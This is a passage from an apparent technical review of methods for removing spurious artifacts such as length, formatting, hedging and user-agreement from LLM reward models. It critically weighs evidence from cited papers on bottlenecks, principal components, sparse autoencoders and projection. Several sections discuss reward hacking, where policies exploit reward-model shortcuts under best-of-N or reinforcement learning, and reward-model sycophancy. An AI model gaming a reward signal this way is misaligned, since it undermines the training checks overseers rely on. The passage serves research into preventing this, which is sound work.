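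Their abstract reports that spurious features fell by 100%, while features relevant to safety became weaker. On RewardBench, an ordinary reward model scored higher on average than the bottleneck model with the best β. They conclude that a bottleneck produces reward models that are specialized for judging safety but are worse at modeling general preferences.

The 100% figure is the most direct evidence that a bottleneck can remove artifacts, but the abstract does not define "spurious", give the number of spurious features, or list scores for individual values of β. The number of features matters because a small set could all disappear by luck. If there were five features and each independently had a 45% chance of surviving, all five would still disappear about 5% of the time. If there were 300 and all of them disappeared, each feature's chance of surviving was probably very low.

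The definition of "spurious" matters even more, since researchers have to decide what each feature represents. *SAFER* (2025), which also applies a sparse autoencoder to a reward model, selects the features whose activation differs most between chosen and rejected responses. It then uses GPT-4o to rate how relevant each feature is to safety, and keeps only those with the top rating of 5. A similar procedure could identify spurious features, but it would rely on a language model to judge which reasons for a preference are good. If "spurious" included any feature unrelated to safety, it could cover nuisance features, which theory predicts will be removed anyway, and perhaps features that matter for other tasks.

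A feature can also disappear from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary while its information stays in the code. In the earlier example, length shifted a coordinate that mainly encoded quality. An autoencoder trained on that code might find a feature for quality and none for length, yet longer responses would still score higher. A test would have to edit the responses themselves to show whether the shortcut is gone.

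The weakening of safety features is easier to interpret, because the reward models were trained on safety data and these features should help predict the label. If they do, the bottleneck reduced preference information along with whatever else it removed. The drop on RewardBench may have a related cause. The benchmark also covers chat and reasoning, and the information needed to judge those rarely decides a safety comparison. Training a bottleneck only on safety comparisons would do little to preserve that information.

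This could also explain the conflict with Miao and colleagues' finding that InfoRM improved RewardBench scores for all four base models. They trained on helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so more of what RewardBench tests would have helped predict their labels. Differences in the base models or in the range of β could matter too. To test whether the training data explains the conflict, one could train both kinds of reward model on the same base model, first with safety pairs alone and then with helpfulness pairs added.

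## Keeping only the strongest features: principal components and top-K codes

An information bottleneck selects what to keep using preference labels, whereas principal component analysis and top-K codes keep whatever has the largest variance or activation. An artifact can rank high or low by these measures, so whether compression removes it depends on how strongly the network represents it.

### Principal components

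Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average embedding from every embedding. It then finds the direction along which the centered embeddings vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. We compress an embedding by keeping its coordinates along the first few components and discarding the rest.

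Suppose an embedding has two independent coordinates, length with a variance of 9 and quality with a variance of 1. The first principal component is length, and keeping only that component retains 90% of the variance. But if people always choose the higher-quality response, the best possible ranking accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, because the compressed embedding contains no information about quality.

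The result also depends on scale. If the network stored length at a tenth of the size, length's variance would be 0.09 and the first component would be quality. A reward head could compensate by multiplying its weight on length by ten, so the two embeddings allow exactly the same scores. Yet PCA keeps the artifact in the original embedding and removes it from the rescaled one.

### Chosen minus rejected

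One way to reduce the influence of the prompt's topic is to run PCA on the differences between paired embeddings. For each preference pair, let z be the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. This subtraction cancels out anything the two responses share.

Taking differences does little to make PCA sensitive to the labels, however. Without centering, PCA depends only on the average of zzᵀ. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z and leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so the components would be the same if every label were reversed. With centering, the covariance matrix is

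Σ = average of zzᵀ − μμᵀ

where μ is the average difference. The labels now matter through μ, but subtracting μμᵀ lowers the variance along the direction that separates chosen from rejected responses. In the example, if both coordinates follow bell curves and people always choose the better response, centering reduces quality's share of the variance from 10% to 4%.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used PCA on differences to build Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs). Each component is a separate reward head, which scores a response by its position along that component. Luo, Yang and colleagues designed DRMs to separate different kinds of preference and adapt to individual users, not to remove artifacts.

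They argue that the weights a reward head learns should lie roughly along a principal component. But the argument assumes that the differences have been centered, which removes the reason to learn any weights. When scores are small, the average loss of a head with weights w is about

0.693 − ½ w·μ + ⅛ × average of (w·z)²

The middle term lowers the loss when chosen responses score higher. Centering sets μ to zero, so this term disappears. The loss is then lowest when w is zero or, if w must have a fixed length, when it points along the direction of least variance. Luo and colleagues describe the link as approximate, but only the experiments can justify using their components.

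### What the components predicted

Luo and colleagues extracted embeddings for 550,000 preference pairs and tested the first 100 principal components on RewardBench and on a test set with separate categories for qualities such as humor and scientific rigor. With embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, the first component alone was 73.5% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 73.3% for a trained head. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, the accuracies were 86.9% and 86.2%, respectively.

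The direction of greatest variance in these embeddings was highly relevant to preferences, probably because the embeddings came from models already trained to score responses. Reward training pushes the embeddings of high- and low-scoring responses apart, which increases the variance along the direction the reward head uses. It would also increase the variance along the direction of a shortcut that the model uses, so keeping the first component would keep the shortcut too.

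Later components did better in particular categories. The table shows results for the Gemma model.

| Category | Trained head | Best of 100 components | Which component |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 10th and 27th |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 13th |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 13th |
| Scientific rigor | 88.1% | 88.1% | 35th |
| Humor | 69.0% | 96.4% | 10th |

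These figures are somewhat inflated because the best component was chosen on the test data. Each category has a little over 80 pairs, and if 100 heads guessed at random on 85 pairs, the best would get about 64% right. That is too low to explain most of the figures in the table, so some components carry information that the single head lacks.

It is harder to say what the components represent. The same component is best for humor and user-friendliness, so it may track something the two share, such as an informal tone. Luo and colleagues did not examine the components by hand, and these categories do not show which components track length or formatting.

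To adapt to a new user, the method scores responses with a weighted sum of components. Each component's weight depends on its loss on a few of the user's preference pairs. With five pairs per category, the Gemma model's average accuracy across the categories rose from 71.4% with the trained head to 90.0%. Random directions weighted the same way reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having examples of the desired preference. Accuracy leveled off at about 100 of the 2,048 components.

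Most of the variance in an embedding is therefore unnecessary for these tests, but the remaining components may still include artifacts. The weighting removes few of them because the weights are proportional to e^−loss, so a component with a loss of 0.3 gets only about 1.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.7. If the user's examples happen to favor longer responses, a length component will also gain weight.

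### Sparse autoencoders and the top-K rule

PCA can find at most as many directions as the embedding has coordinates, and it describes every response with the same few. A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger dictionary of features and describes each response with a different small subset. With a top-K rule, it turns a vector h into a code c and then tries to rebuild h from the code:

c = TopK(E(h − m))

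ĥ = Dc + m

The matrix E computes an activation for each feature, and TopK sets all but the K largest to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction in the embedding, and m is a learned constant. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and does not use preference labels.

Suppose a dictionary has six features, K is 2, and a long response correctly names the South African president. The table shows each feature's activation and how much it would add to the score in a reward model that used all six.

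| Feature | Activation | Reward weight | Points | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African politics | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Long response | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Right president | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.80 | No |
| Advice to check a source | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| Bulleted list | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | No |
| Polite closing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | No |

The code keeps the features for topic and length. If the features' directions are orthogonal unit vectors, dropping a feature adds the square of its activation to the reconstruction error. The two remaining features therefore account for 86% of the vector's squared norm. But the score falls from 3.39 to 1.00, all of it now from the length feature. Raising K to 3 restores the feature for the right president but does not remove the one for length.

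Training can change this outcome if it also adjusts the network beneath the autoencoder. It can then increase the activation of features that help predict the label until they are among the top K. Correctness and length both predict the label, so training can increase the activation of both.

### Two uses of K

The K in a top-K code limits how many features are active in one response, not how many the reward model can use overall. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a reward model with this kind of code. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its settings give a dictionary of 65,536 features, with 192 active at a time. The choice of which features are active can convey nearly 1,900 bits, not counting the sizes of the activations. A sparse code can therefore hold far more than the single bit in a preference label, including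 information about length and formatting.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses K differently. It selects 128 features that are active more often in chosen responses and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. For every response, the reward model uses only these 256 features from the dictionary.

They also select features by their link to the label instead of activation size. This solves the problem in the six-feature example, where the largest feature was irrelevant to preferences, but it tends to select artifacts because artifacts predict the label. Suppose a length feature is active in 60 of 100 chosen responses and 40 of 100 rejected ones. Another feature, which detects when a response points out a false assumption in the question, is active in 8 chosen responses and no rejected ones. The differences are 20 and 8 percentage points, so SparseRM would rank length higher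 even though the other feature never favors the wrong response.

*SAFER* ranks features by a relative difference instead:

(chosen − rejected) / (chosen + rejected + C)

Here "chosen" and "rejected" are a feature's total activations in the two groups, and C is a constant that keeps very rare features from dominating. If every activation in the example has size 1 and C is 10, length scores 0.18 and the false-assumption feature scores 0.44, so the order reverses. This measure is less likely to miss rare but decisive features, though it is also more likely to keep a rare artifact.

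A ranking based on labels cannot distinguish good reasons from artifacts. *SAFER* uses GPT-4o's safety ratings to make that distinction. In a separate check on 500 randomly chosen features, those ratings matched human annotators' ratings more than 80% of the time.

### What sparsity costs in accuracy

SARM takes its features from the last token of the response, halfway through the language model. Zhang and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on web text, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would describe whole sentences. They then discarded the upper half of the language model, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the lower half and a linear reward head on 80,000 preference pairs.

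SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an uncompressed reward model with nearly twice as many parameters. A version with a randomly initialized encoder scored 68.4, so the pretrained features helped. But the training recipe may also explain SARM's lead over other reward models. Measuring the effect of the sparse code would require training the same half-size network on the same data with an ordinary reward head, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

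They did vary K in a smaller model based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Raising K from 48 to 240 increased the overall score only from 62.0 to 62.9. The layer they read the features from mattered much more. The score was 36.2 a quarter of the way up the network, 62.5 halfway and 64.2 three-quarters of the way. If sparsity helped by removing artifacts, one might expect a fivefold change in K to have more effect, although RewardBench 2 may not detect the difference.

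SparseRM allows a more direct comparison. Liu and colleagues took representations from layer 31 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, without training it further, and trained small reward heads on different versions of these representations. They used safety data (SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
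|---|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Positions along 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Positions along random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Sparse activations of selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Selecting 256 directions reduced performance by at most 0.3 points. Using the sparse activations reduced it by about another 2 points, so SparseRM instead measures how far the full representation extends along each selected feature's direction, even when that feature would not normally be among the top features. SparseRM is therefore a low-dimensional projection, like PCA, but a sparse autoencoder and the labels determine its directions.

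The projection recovers accuracy but lets features leak into each other's measurements. Suppose the direction for untrue remarks has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the direction for length. If a response extends 30 units along the length direction, its length alone adds 3 units to its measurement for untrue remarks. A sparse code could set the feature for untrue remarks to zero, but the projection passes the 3 units on to the reward head.

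Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with SparseRM did slightly better than those trained with the full representation. The policy wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, the reward model filtered out pairs in which the incorrect answer scored higher, and direct preference optimization trained the policy on the remaining pairs. The policies scored 79.9% with SparseRM and 78.7% with the full representation on SafeRLHF, 60.4% and 59.5% on Red-Teaming, and 65.2% and 64.9% on TruthfulQA.

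The SparseRM paper attributes the gains to features that are more stable when the data changes. As evidence, it shows that the vectors for the policy's responses and the training responses point in more similar directions after projection. But compression can raise this similarity without improving the reward model. For example, giving every response the same vector would make the similarity perfect and the reward model useless. The gains are small enough that confirming them would need repeated runs, and they do not show whether SparseRM relies less on any artifact.

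### Content or style?

The features' names are meant to show what a reward model relies on. Liu and colleagues looked up the top ten features for TruthfulQA in Neuronpedia, an online catalog of autoencoder features. They list four as directly related to judging whether a statement is correct:

- "Concluding or summarizing statements"
- "Negation or disagreement"
- "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling"
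- "WRONG, untrue remarks"

Only the last clearly concerns truth, and it is ambiguous. It might be active when a response is false or when a response says something else is false. These cases have opposite implications for the response's quality in TruthfulQA, where a good answer often corrects a misconception.

Negation is also a good candidate for an artifact, although it appears to be part of the content. When a question rests on a false belief, the correct answer is more likely to deny something, so negation predicts the label. If the questions had true assumptions instead, a reward model that favored negation would prefer wrong answers. The joking feature is partly informative because jokes are often literally false. Ending with a summary is a matter of style, since a false answer can have one too.

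In SARM, a feature that GPT-4o described as "ethical considerations" has a positive weight. Its example contexts include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A stock closing phrase that has nothing to do with ethics can therefore raise the score by activating this feature.

Another feature with a positive weight covers numerical calculations. Two of its examples appear to come from the same heat problem, but one gives the answer as 2,496 joules and the other as 2,508. They cannot both be right, so the feature probably detects the presence of a calculation, whether or not it is correct. Other features might still distinguish the two answers.

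We would learn more by removing the closing phrase from a response and measuring how much the "ethical considerations" feature and the score change than by relying on the feature's name.

### Using features to clean the data

Developers can also use sparse features without compressing the reward model itself. *SAFER* reads features three-quarters of the way through a trained reward model, with 64 of 16,384 active at a time. GPT-4o then screens the features, leaving 32 related to safety. Developers can use these to find preference pairs in which the chosen response looks less safe than the rejected one, remove the most suspicious pairs, and train a new, uncompressed reward model on the rest.

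Removing 4% of the pairs raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 94.9% to 96.5%, while removing 4% at random lowered it to 94.3%. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the same cut raised accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%, while random removal raised it to 93.0%. Larger cuts gave smaller gains, perhaps because they also removed unusual but useful pairs.

The benefit here comes from knowing which features to trust, since the final model keeps its full embedding. The same approach could in principle find pairs that seem to have been decided by length or formatting, but only if GPT-4o, or whoever reviews the features, recognizes the artifact.

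### Sparsity from a prior

Instead of setting a fixed K, a reward model can learn features under a statistical assumption that most of them are close to zero. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, call their version the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM). It turns an embedding into a set of random factors, none of which can be negative. The score is

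r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

where θ contains the factors for one response and Φ contains weights shared by all responses. The weights cannot be negative either, so a response never loses points for having a factor and can only fail to gain them.

The training loss adds a KL penalty that pulls both the factors and the weights toward a gamma distribution, a standard choice when most values should be small. BNRM therefore works much like InfoRM, but with a gamma distribution instead of a normal one. Duan and colleagues argue that sparse factors separate the reasons for a preference and that sparse weights then suppress the spurious ones.

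But, as in InfoRM, the penalty treats length and correctness alike. It is also very weak, with a recommended coefficient of 0.00001. A length cue that is right 60% of the time lowers the loss by about 0.02, so the model would benefit from keeping it unless it added more than about 2,000 nats to the KL divergence for each pair. If BNRM does reduce length bias, the size of this penalty is probably not the only reason.

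The main evidence on length comes from RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the wrong response is longer and has more formatting. Across these responses, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for BNRM, which used no length labels. Both reward models were built on the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on the same 40,000 pairs.

However, accuracy on the same benchmark barely supports it. BNRM's result for the hard pairs is calculated here from its overall average.

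| RM-Bench pairs | Ordinary | BNRM |
|---|---|---|
| Style favors the correct response | 76.4% | 82.9% |
| Style is similar | 61.7% | 62.1% |
| Style favors the wrong response | 33.6% | about 36% |

BNRM still chose the wrong response in nearly two-thirds of the hard pairs, while random guessing would be wrong in half. The gap between the first and last rows grew from 43 to 47 points. Nearly all the improvement in the overall average came from safety pairs, where accuracy rose from 75.1% to 86.5%.

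Both results can be right because they measure different things. The correlation compares responses to different prompts, so it falls if the reward model stops giving higher scores on prompts that call for long answers. Accuracy and best-of-N selection depend only on how responses to the same prompt compare. BNRM may have reduced the influence of length more across prompts than within a prompt.

BNRM also did better than an ordinary reward model on broader tests, but it did not consistently beat InfoRM. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 pairs, the RewardBench averages were 64.5% for the ordinary model, 71.2% for InfoRM and 72.5% for BNRM. With a newer Gemma model and 400,000 pairs, InfoRM scored 80.7% and BNRM 79.5%. The gains over the ordinary model may therefore come mostly from noise and regularization in general, rather than from sparsity.

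Duan and colleagues report that reward hacking occurred under best-of-N with an ordinary reward model, where the gold score fell at high KL divergence. With BNRM, the gold score continued to follow the reward model's score. They also trained two policies by reinforcement learning and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge and skills. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting models, but averaging their individual benchmark results gives only 7.5 and 0.2. Most of the 7.5-point gain came from two reading and trivia benchmarks.

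Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy and its starting model. On average, they preferred the policy's answer 51% of the time and the starting model's 31%. This suggests that the reward model is useful, but showing that BNRM reduced hacking would require a comparison with a policy trained against an ordinary reward model.

### Finding and removing a shortcut

Sparsity is most useful for inspection. With a linear head on a sparse code, each active feature adds its activation times its weight to the score, so a developer can list the features that contributed most. If one of them represents length, setting its weight to zero removes its contribution without changing the contributions of the others. A principal component is harder to edit this way because it usually mixes many properties.

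Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of editing on a safety feature. Changing its weight raised the scores of the preferred responses to safety prompts, while the scores of all other responses, including the rejected responses to the same prompts, stayed nearly the same. They changed a feature they wanted to strengthen, so the experiment shows that targeted edits are possible but not that they can remove a shortcut. They also reported how the scores changed, but not whether the ranking improved.

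Removal is harder when the autoencoder splits a concept among several features. For example, it might have separate features for long essays, long code samples and long lists. If five such features share the length bonus equally, setting one weight to zero removes only a fifth of it. SARM's examples may include such an overlap, since the same sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

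Mixed features create the opposite problem. Setting the weight of SARM's "ethical considerations" feature to zero would stop the model from rewarding the stock closing phrase, but it would also remove credit for sound advice about privacy.

An autoencoder can also miss a property entirely. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, contains everything the active features do not describe. Training keeps this error small overall but doesn't account for how much it matters for preferences, so a subtle sign of a factual mistake can end up there. If the reward head receives only the sparse code, it loses that information, which may be part of the reason SparseRM scores about 2 points lower with sparse activations. If the head receives the full representation, a shortcut in the reconstruction error can affect the score without appearing in any list of active features.

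## Removing a named artifact from a trained model

Bottlenecks, principal components and top-K codes all discard information by a general rule. A developer who suspects a particular artifact can instead find the direction in the embedding that represents it and remove only that direction. This leaves 4,095 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional embedding. The reward model needs no retraining, but the developer has to name the artifact and supply examples that differ in it.

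### From examples to a direction

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues start with two groups of responses, one with the artifact and one without. They average the embeddings in each group, subtract, and scale the result to unit size:

d = average of h⁺ − average of h⁻

p = d / ‖d‖

For example, to find the direction for expressed uncertainty, they pair "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" with "The answer is 12". Both groups have the same question and answer, so their contribution cancels out.

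Null-space projection then removes an embedding's component along p:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, and α = 0.5 removes half of it. To remove several artifacts, Fein and colleagues first make the directions perpendicular to each other, then subtract each component in turn.

If the reward head is linear, the new score is

w·h′ + b = (w − α(w·p)p)·h + b

so projecting the embedding is the same as changing the head's weights. If w is at right angles to p, nothing changes, because the head was not using the artifact in the first place.

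### What else the projection removes

Suppose each unit of length moves an embedding by (1, 0) and each unit of quality moves it by (0.6, 0.8). With the reward head w = (1, 0.25), a unit of length adds 1 point to the score and a unit of quality adds 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 points. Projecting out the length direction changes the head to (0, 0.25), so length adds nothing and a unit of quality adds only 0.2 points.

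The ranking would still be right if only quality remained in the score, but another feature can reverse it. Suppose a friendly closing adds 0.3 points through a third coordinate. A response that is one unit better than an equally long response with a friendly closing beats it by 0.5 points before the projection, but loses to it by 0.1 points afterward.

If q is the quality direction, the projection lowers the points for quality by α(w·p)(p·q), which is 1 × 0.6 in this example. This reduction is zero if p and q are at right angles or if the head gives p zero weight.

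A different kind of projection can avoid this loss. Linear concept erasure changes a representation so that no linear classifier can detect a given concept in it. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues show that a projection P achieves this exactly when

P Σ_xz = 0

where Σ_xz is the covariance between the embedding and the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this covariance points along the difference of means, so the projection with α = 1 meets the condition on the examples that define p. But the condition fixes only which direction must vanish. Belrose and colleagues use the remaining freedom to change the embeddings as little as possible on average, which usually means projecting at an oblique angle. In the example, a response with length ℓ and quality g has the embedding (ℓ + 0.6g, 0.8g). If length and quality are unrelated in the data, their method turns this into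 (0.6g, 0.8g), and quality keeps its full 0.8 points.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also requires that the covariance between the embedding and a task label stay the same. No projection can meet this requirement and remove the concept if the concept and the label covary with the same direction. For a reward model, the natural task label is the preference label, and an artifact accounts for part of that label's covariance with the embedding. In the example, erasing length while keeping that covariance would transfer length's share of it to quality.

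None of these methods helps if the examples differ in more than the artifact. Suppose length lies along (1, 0), quality lies along (0, 1), and the head is (1, 1). If the long examples are also somewhat better than the short ones, the difference of means might be (1, 0.5). Projecting it out changes the head to (−0.2, 0.4), so the reward model gives quality less than half its original weight and penalizes length.

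### Length, uncertainty and position

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three are from the Skywork family, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. The others are an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from AllenAI and an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

The length test used grade-school math problems, where an answer can be much longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had an incorrect solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

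| Reward model | Concise | Padded | Padded, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model's apparent accuracy on padded solutions depended on length, and without length the model did no better than chance. The four newer models had the opposite problem, since padding made them more likely to choose the wrong solution. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and may have overcorrected. The projection narrowed the gap in both cases, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point in the newer models.

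Uncertainty had a larger effect. Prefacing a correct answer with doubt lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After the projection, the average drop was close to zero.

After the projection, Skywork-Llama's scores for hesitation also partly reflected its own ability to answer, which the bias had hidden. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, it originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hesitant version almost every time, whether or not it could identify that answer as correct. After the projection, it favored the direct version 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% of the time on questions it got wrong.

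Position bias means scoring an answer differently depending on where it appears in a list of options. With four options per math question, the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across positions was 27.7 points, and projection reduced it to 4.3. Projection left Skywork-Llama's standard deviation almost unchanged, at 7.7 points compared with 7.6 before. When the options appeared in a sentence instead, Skywork-Llama's accuracy differed by 24 points between the first and last positions, and projection reduced this gap by only 5 points.

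### The effect on other responses

Fein and colleagues tested whether a direction learned from math problems applies elsewhere by measuring the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2. The correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for the DeBERTa model. For the other four models, it was already positive and rose slightly, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model.

They see the rise as a correction, because these models had penalized padding in the math test. But that test compares padded and concise versions of one solution, while the RewardBench 2 correlation pools responses to many prompts, some of which call for long answers. A reward model can penalize padding in arithmetic and still give too much credit for length in an essay. Removing a single "length" direction would then correct the arithmetic penalty but worsen the bias in essays, and the pooled correlation cannot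 show whether that happened.

Projecting out length, position and uncertainty together reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% on RewardBench 2 to 69.3%. The AllenAI model had the largest drop, 1.9 points, and removing length alone caused all of it.

Fein and colleagues conclude that the projections do not significantly degrade accuracy, based on a test of whether the loss is smaller than 5 points. They chose this margin because the top five models on the leaderboard spanned about 5 points, so an edit could drop the leading model to fifth place and still pass. The test is even less informative for the DeBERTa model, which scored 26.4% on a benchmark where random guessing gets about 25%. Replacing its scores with random numbers would lower its accuracy by less than 2 points. The actual losses are reassuring mainly because they are around 1 point.

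Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In Skywork-Qwen 8B, accuracy stayed at 85.4% after the combined projection, but the average margin between correct and incorrect responses fell from 10.7 points to 5.5. Some of the original margin may have come from the artifacts. In reinforcement learning, however, halving every margin has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so a developer who compares policies trained with the original and projected reward models would have to adjust for the change in scale.

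### How much to remove

Fein and colleagues set α to 1 in most of their experiments. They varied it in a calibration test, which shows most clearly that a biased direction can also carry useful information.

They added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should favor high confidence on questions where it can identify the right answer and low confidence elsewhere. The table shows the correlation between the confidence level each model favored and its ability to identify the right answer, after removing the directions for the three confidence levels at different strengths.

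| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

In Skywork-Qwen 8B, full removal doubled the correlation, so the component along these directions was mostly a blanket preference for confident claims. In the two Llama models, full removal cut the correlation by more than half. Their scores for confidence partly tracked whether they could verify the answer, and the projection removed that information along with the bias.

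The collapse at α = 1.5 has a different cause. At that strength, the component along p is half its original size with its sign reversed, so it shifts the old reward head's output in the opposite direction from before. At α = 0.5, the component is also half its original size but keeps its sign. Only α = 1 deletes information from the embedding, so a new reward head could do equally well at α = 0.5 or α = 1.5.

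No single strength was best for all five models, and finding the best strength for each requires questions with known answers. For an artifact such as tone in open-ended writing, such questions may not exist.

### Why sycophancy resisted

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models switched to it on 24% (Skywork-Qwen 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of these questions.

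Projecting out the direction for agreement reduced both harmful and helpful agreement in Skywork-Qwen 8B. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions it had answered incorrectly by itself, its agreement with users who were right also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The AllenAI model got worse on both measures in multiple-choice math. Its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its agreement with right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

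When a reward model has a linear head, it is difficult to penalize harmful agreement without also penalizing harmless agreement. If the embedding represents agreement the same way whether the user is right or wrong, the head has to add or subtract the same number of points in both cases. Treating them differently requires a feature for agreeing with a user who is wrong, and removing a direction from the embedding cannot create that feature.

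Fein and colleagues repeated the projection to look for further evidence. They trained a linear classifier to tell two groups of embeddings apart, projected out the direction it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models.

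| Groups to tell apart | First classifier | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hesitant and direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions in a list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong and right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

One direction holds nearly all the information about uncertainty and position that a linear classifier can detect. The same is true of length in most of the models, but in the smallest Skywork model the second classifier still reached 0.77 for length, so a new reward head trained on that model's projected embeddings could learn to use length again.

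The sycophancy row measures something different from the other rows. Its classifiers had to distinguish harmful agreement from helpful agreement, rather than agreement from disagreement. Their poor results are consistent with the explanation above, because the embedding barely separates the two kinds of agreement, but they do not show that agreement itself is spread over many directions.

The last row concerns a bias that Fein and colleagues discovered. For 4,800 responses, they measured how much more likely each one was under a particular language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The analysis does not control for quality, so this could reflect a preference for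 a familiar style or the quality of the text.

Fein and colleagues group model style with sycophancy as a complex bias that a linear projection cannot fix. Their classifier results only weakly support this, because a single projection brought the AUC for style close to 0.5 in four of the five models, much as it did for uncertainty. A better reason for caution is that a recognizable style probably includes many properties, some of which improve a response.

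### Selecting the best of 64

The test closest to practical use was best-of-N selection with 64 candidates per prompt. Fein and colleagues learned a new length direction from 293 general prompts by comparing the two longest candidates with the two shortest. On 512 other prompts, removing this direction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length among candidates for the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04.

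An earlier correction, tested for comparison, adjusts scores by a length trend fitted across all prompts. It reduced the correlation between length and score in the pooled responses from 0.316 to 0.037, but left an average correlation of 0.116 within prompts, slightly more than the original models had. The pooled result was misleading because best-of-N compares only candidates for the same prompt.

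In length-adjusted comparisons, the projected models' selections beat the original models' selections 51–54% of the time for four reward models, but only 46% of the time for the AllenAI model. The two longest candidates for a prompt may also be the most complete or the most repetitive, so the removed direction probably mixes length with other properties, as in the earlier example with the head (−0.2, 0.4).

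On math problems, where correctness is easy to check, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. Removing length improved selection only where the reward model had relied on length heavily.

### Switching off formatting features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed formatting features from earlier layers of six Llama reward models, rather than a single direction from the final embedding. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses with Markdown formatting and a plain version of each with the same words. To find features that were consistently more active in the formatted version, they ran both versions through existing sparse autoencoders and ranked the features by their average increase in activation divided by how much that increase varied.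 They set the top ten features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong response has more formatting, rose by 7.3 points on average, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the features were in the first few layers, where networks tend to represent surface details such as Markdown symbols.

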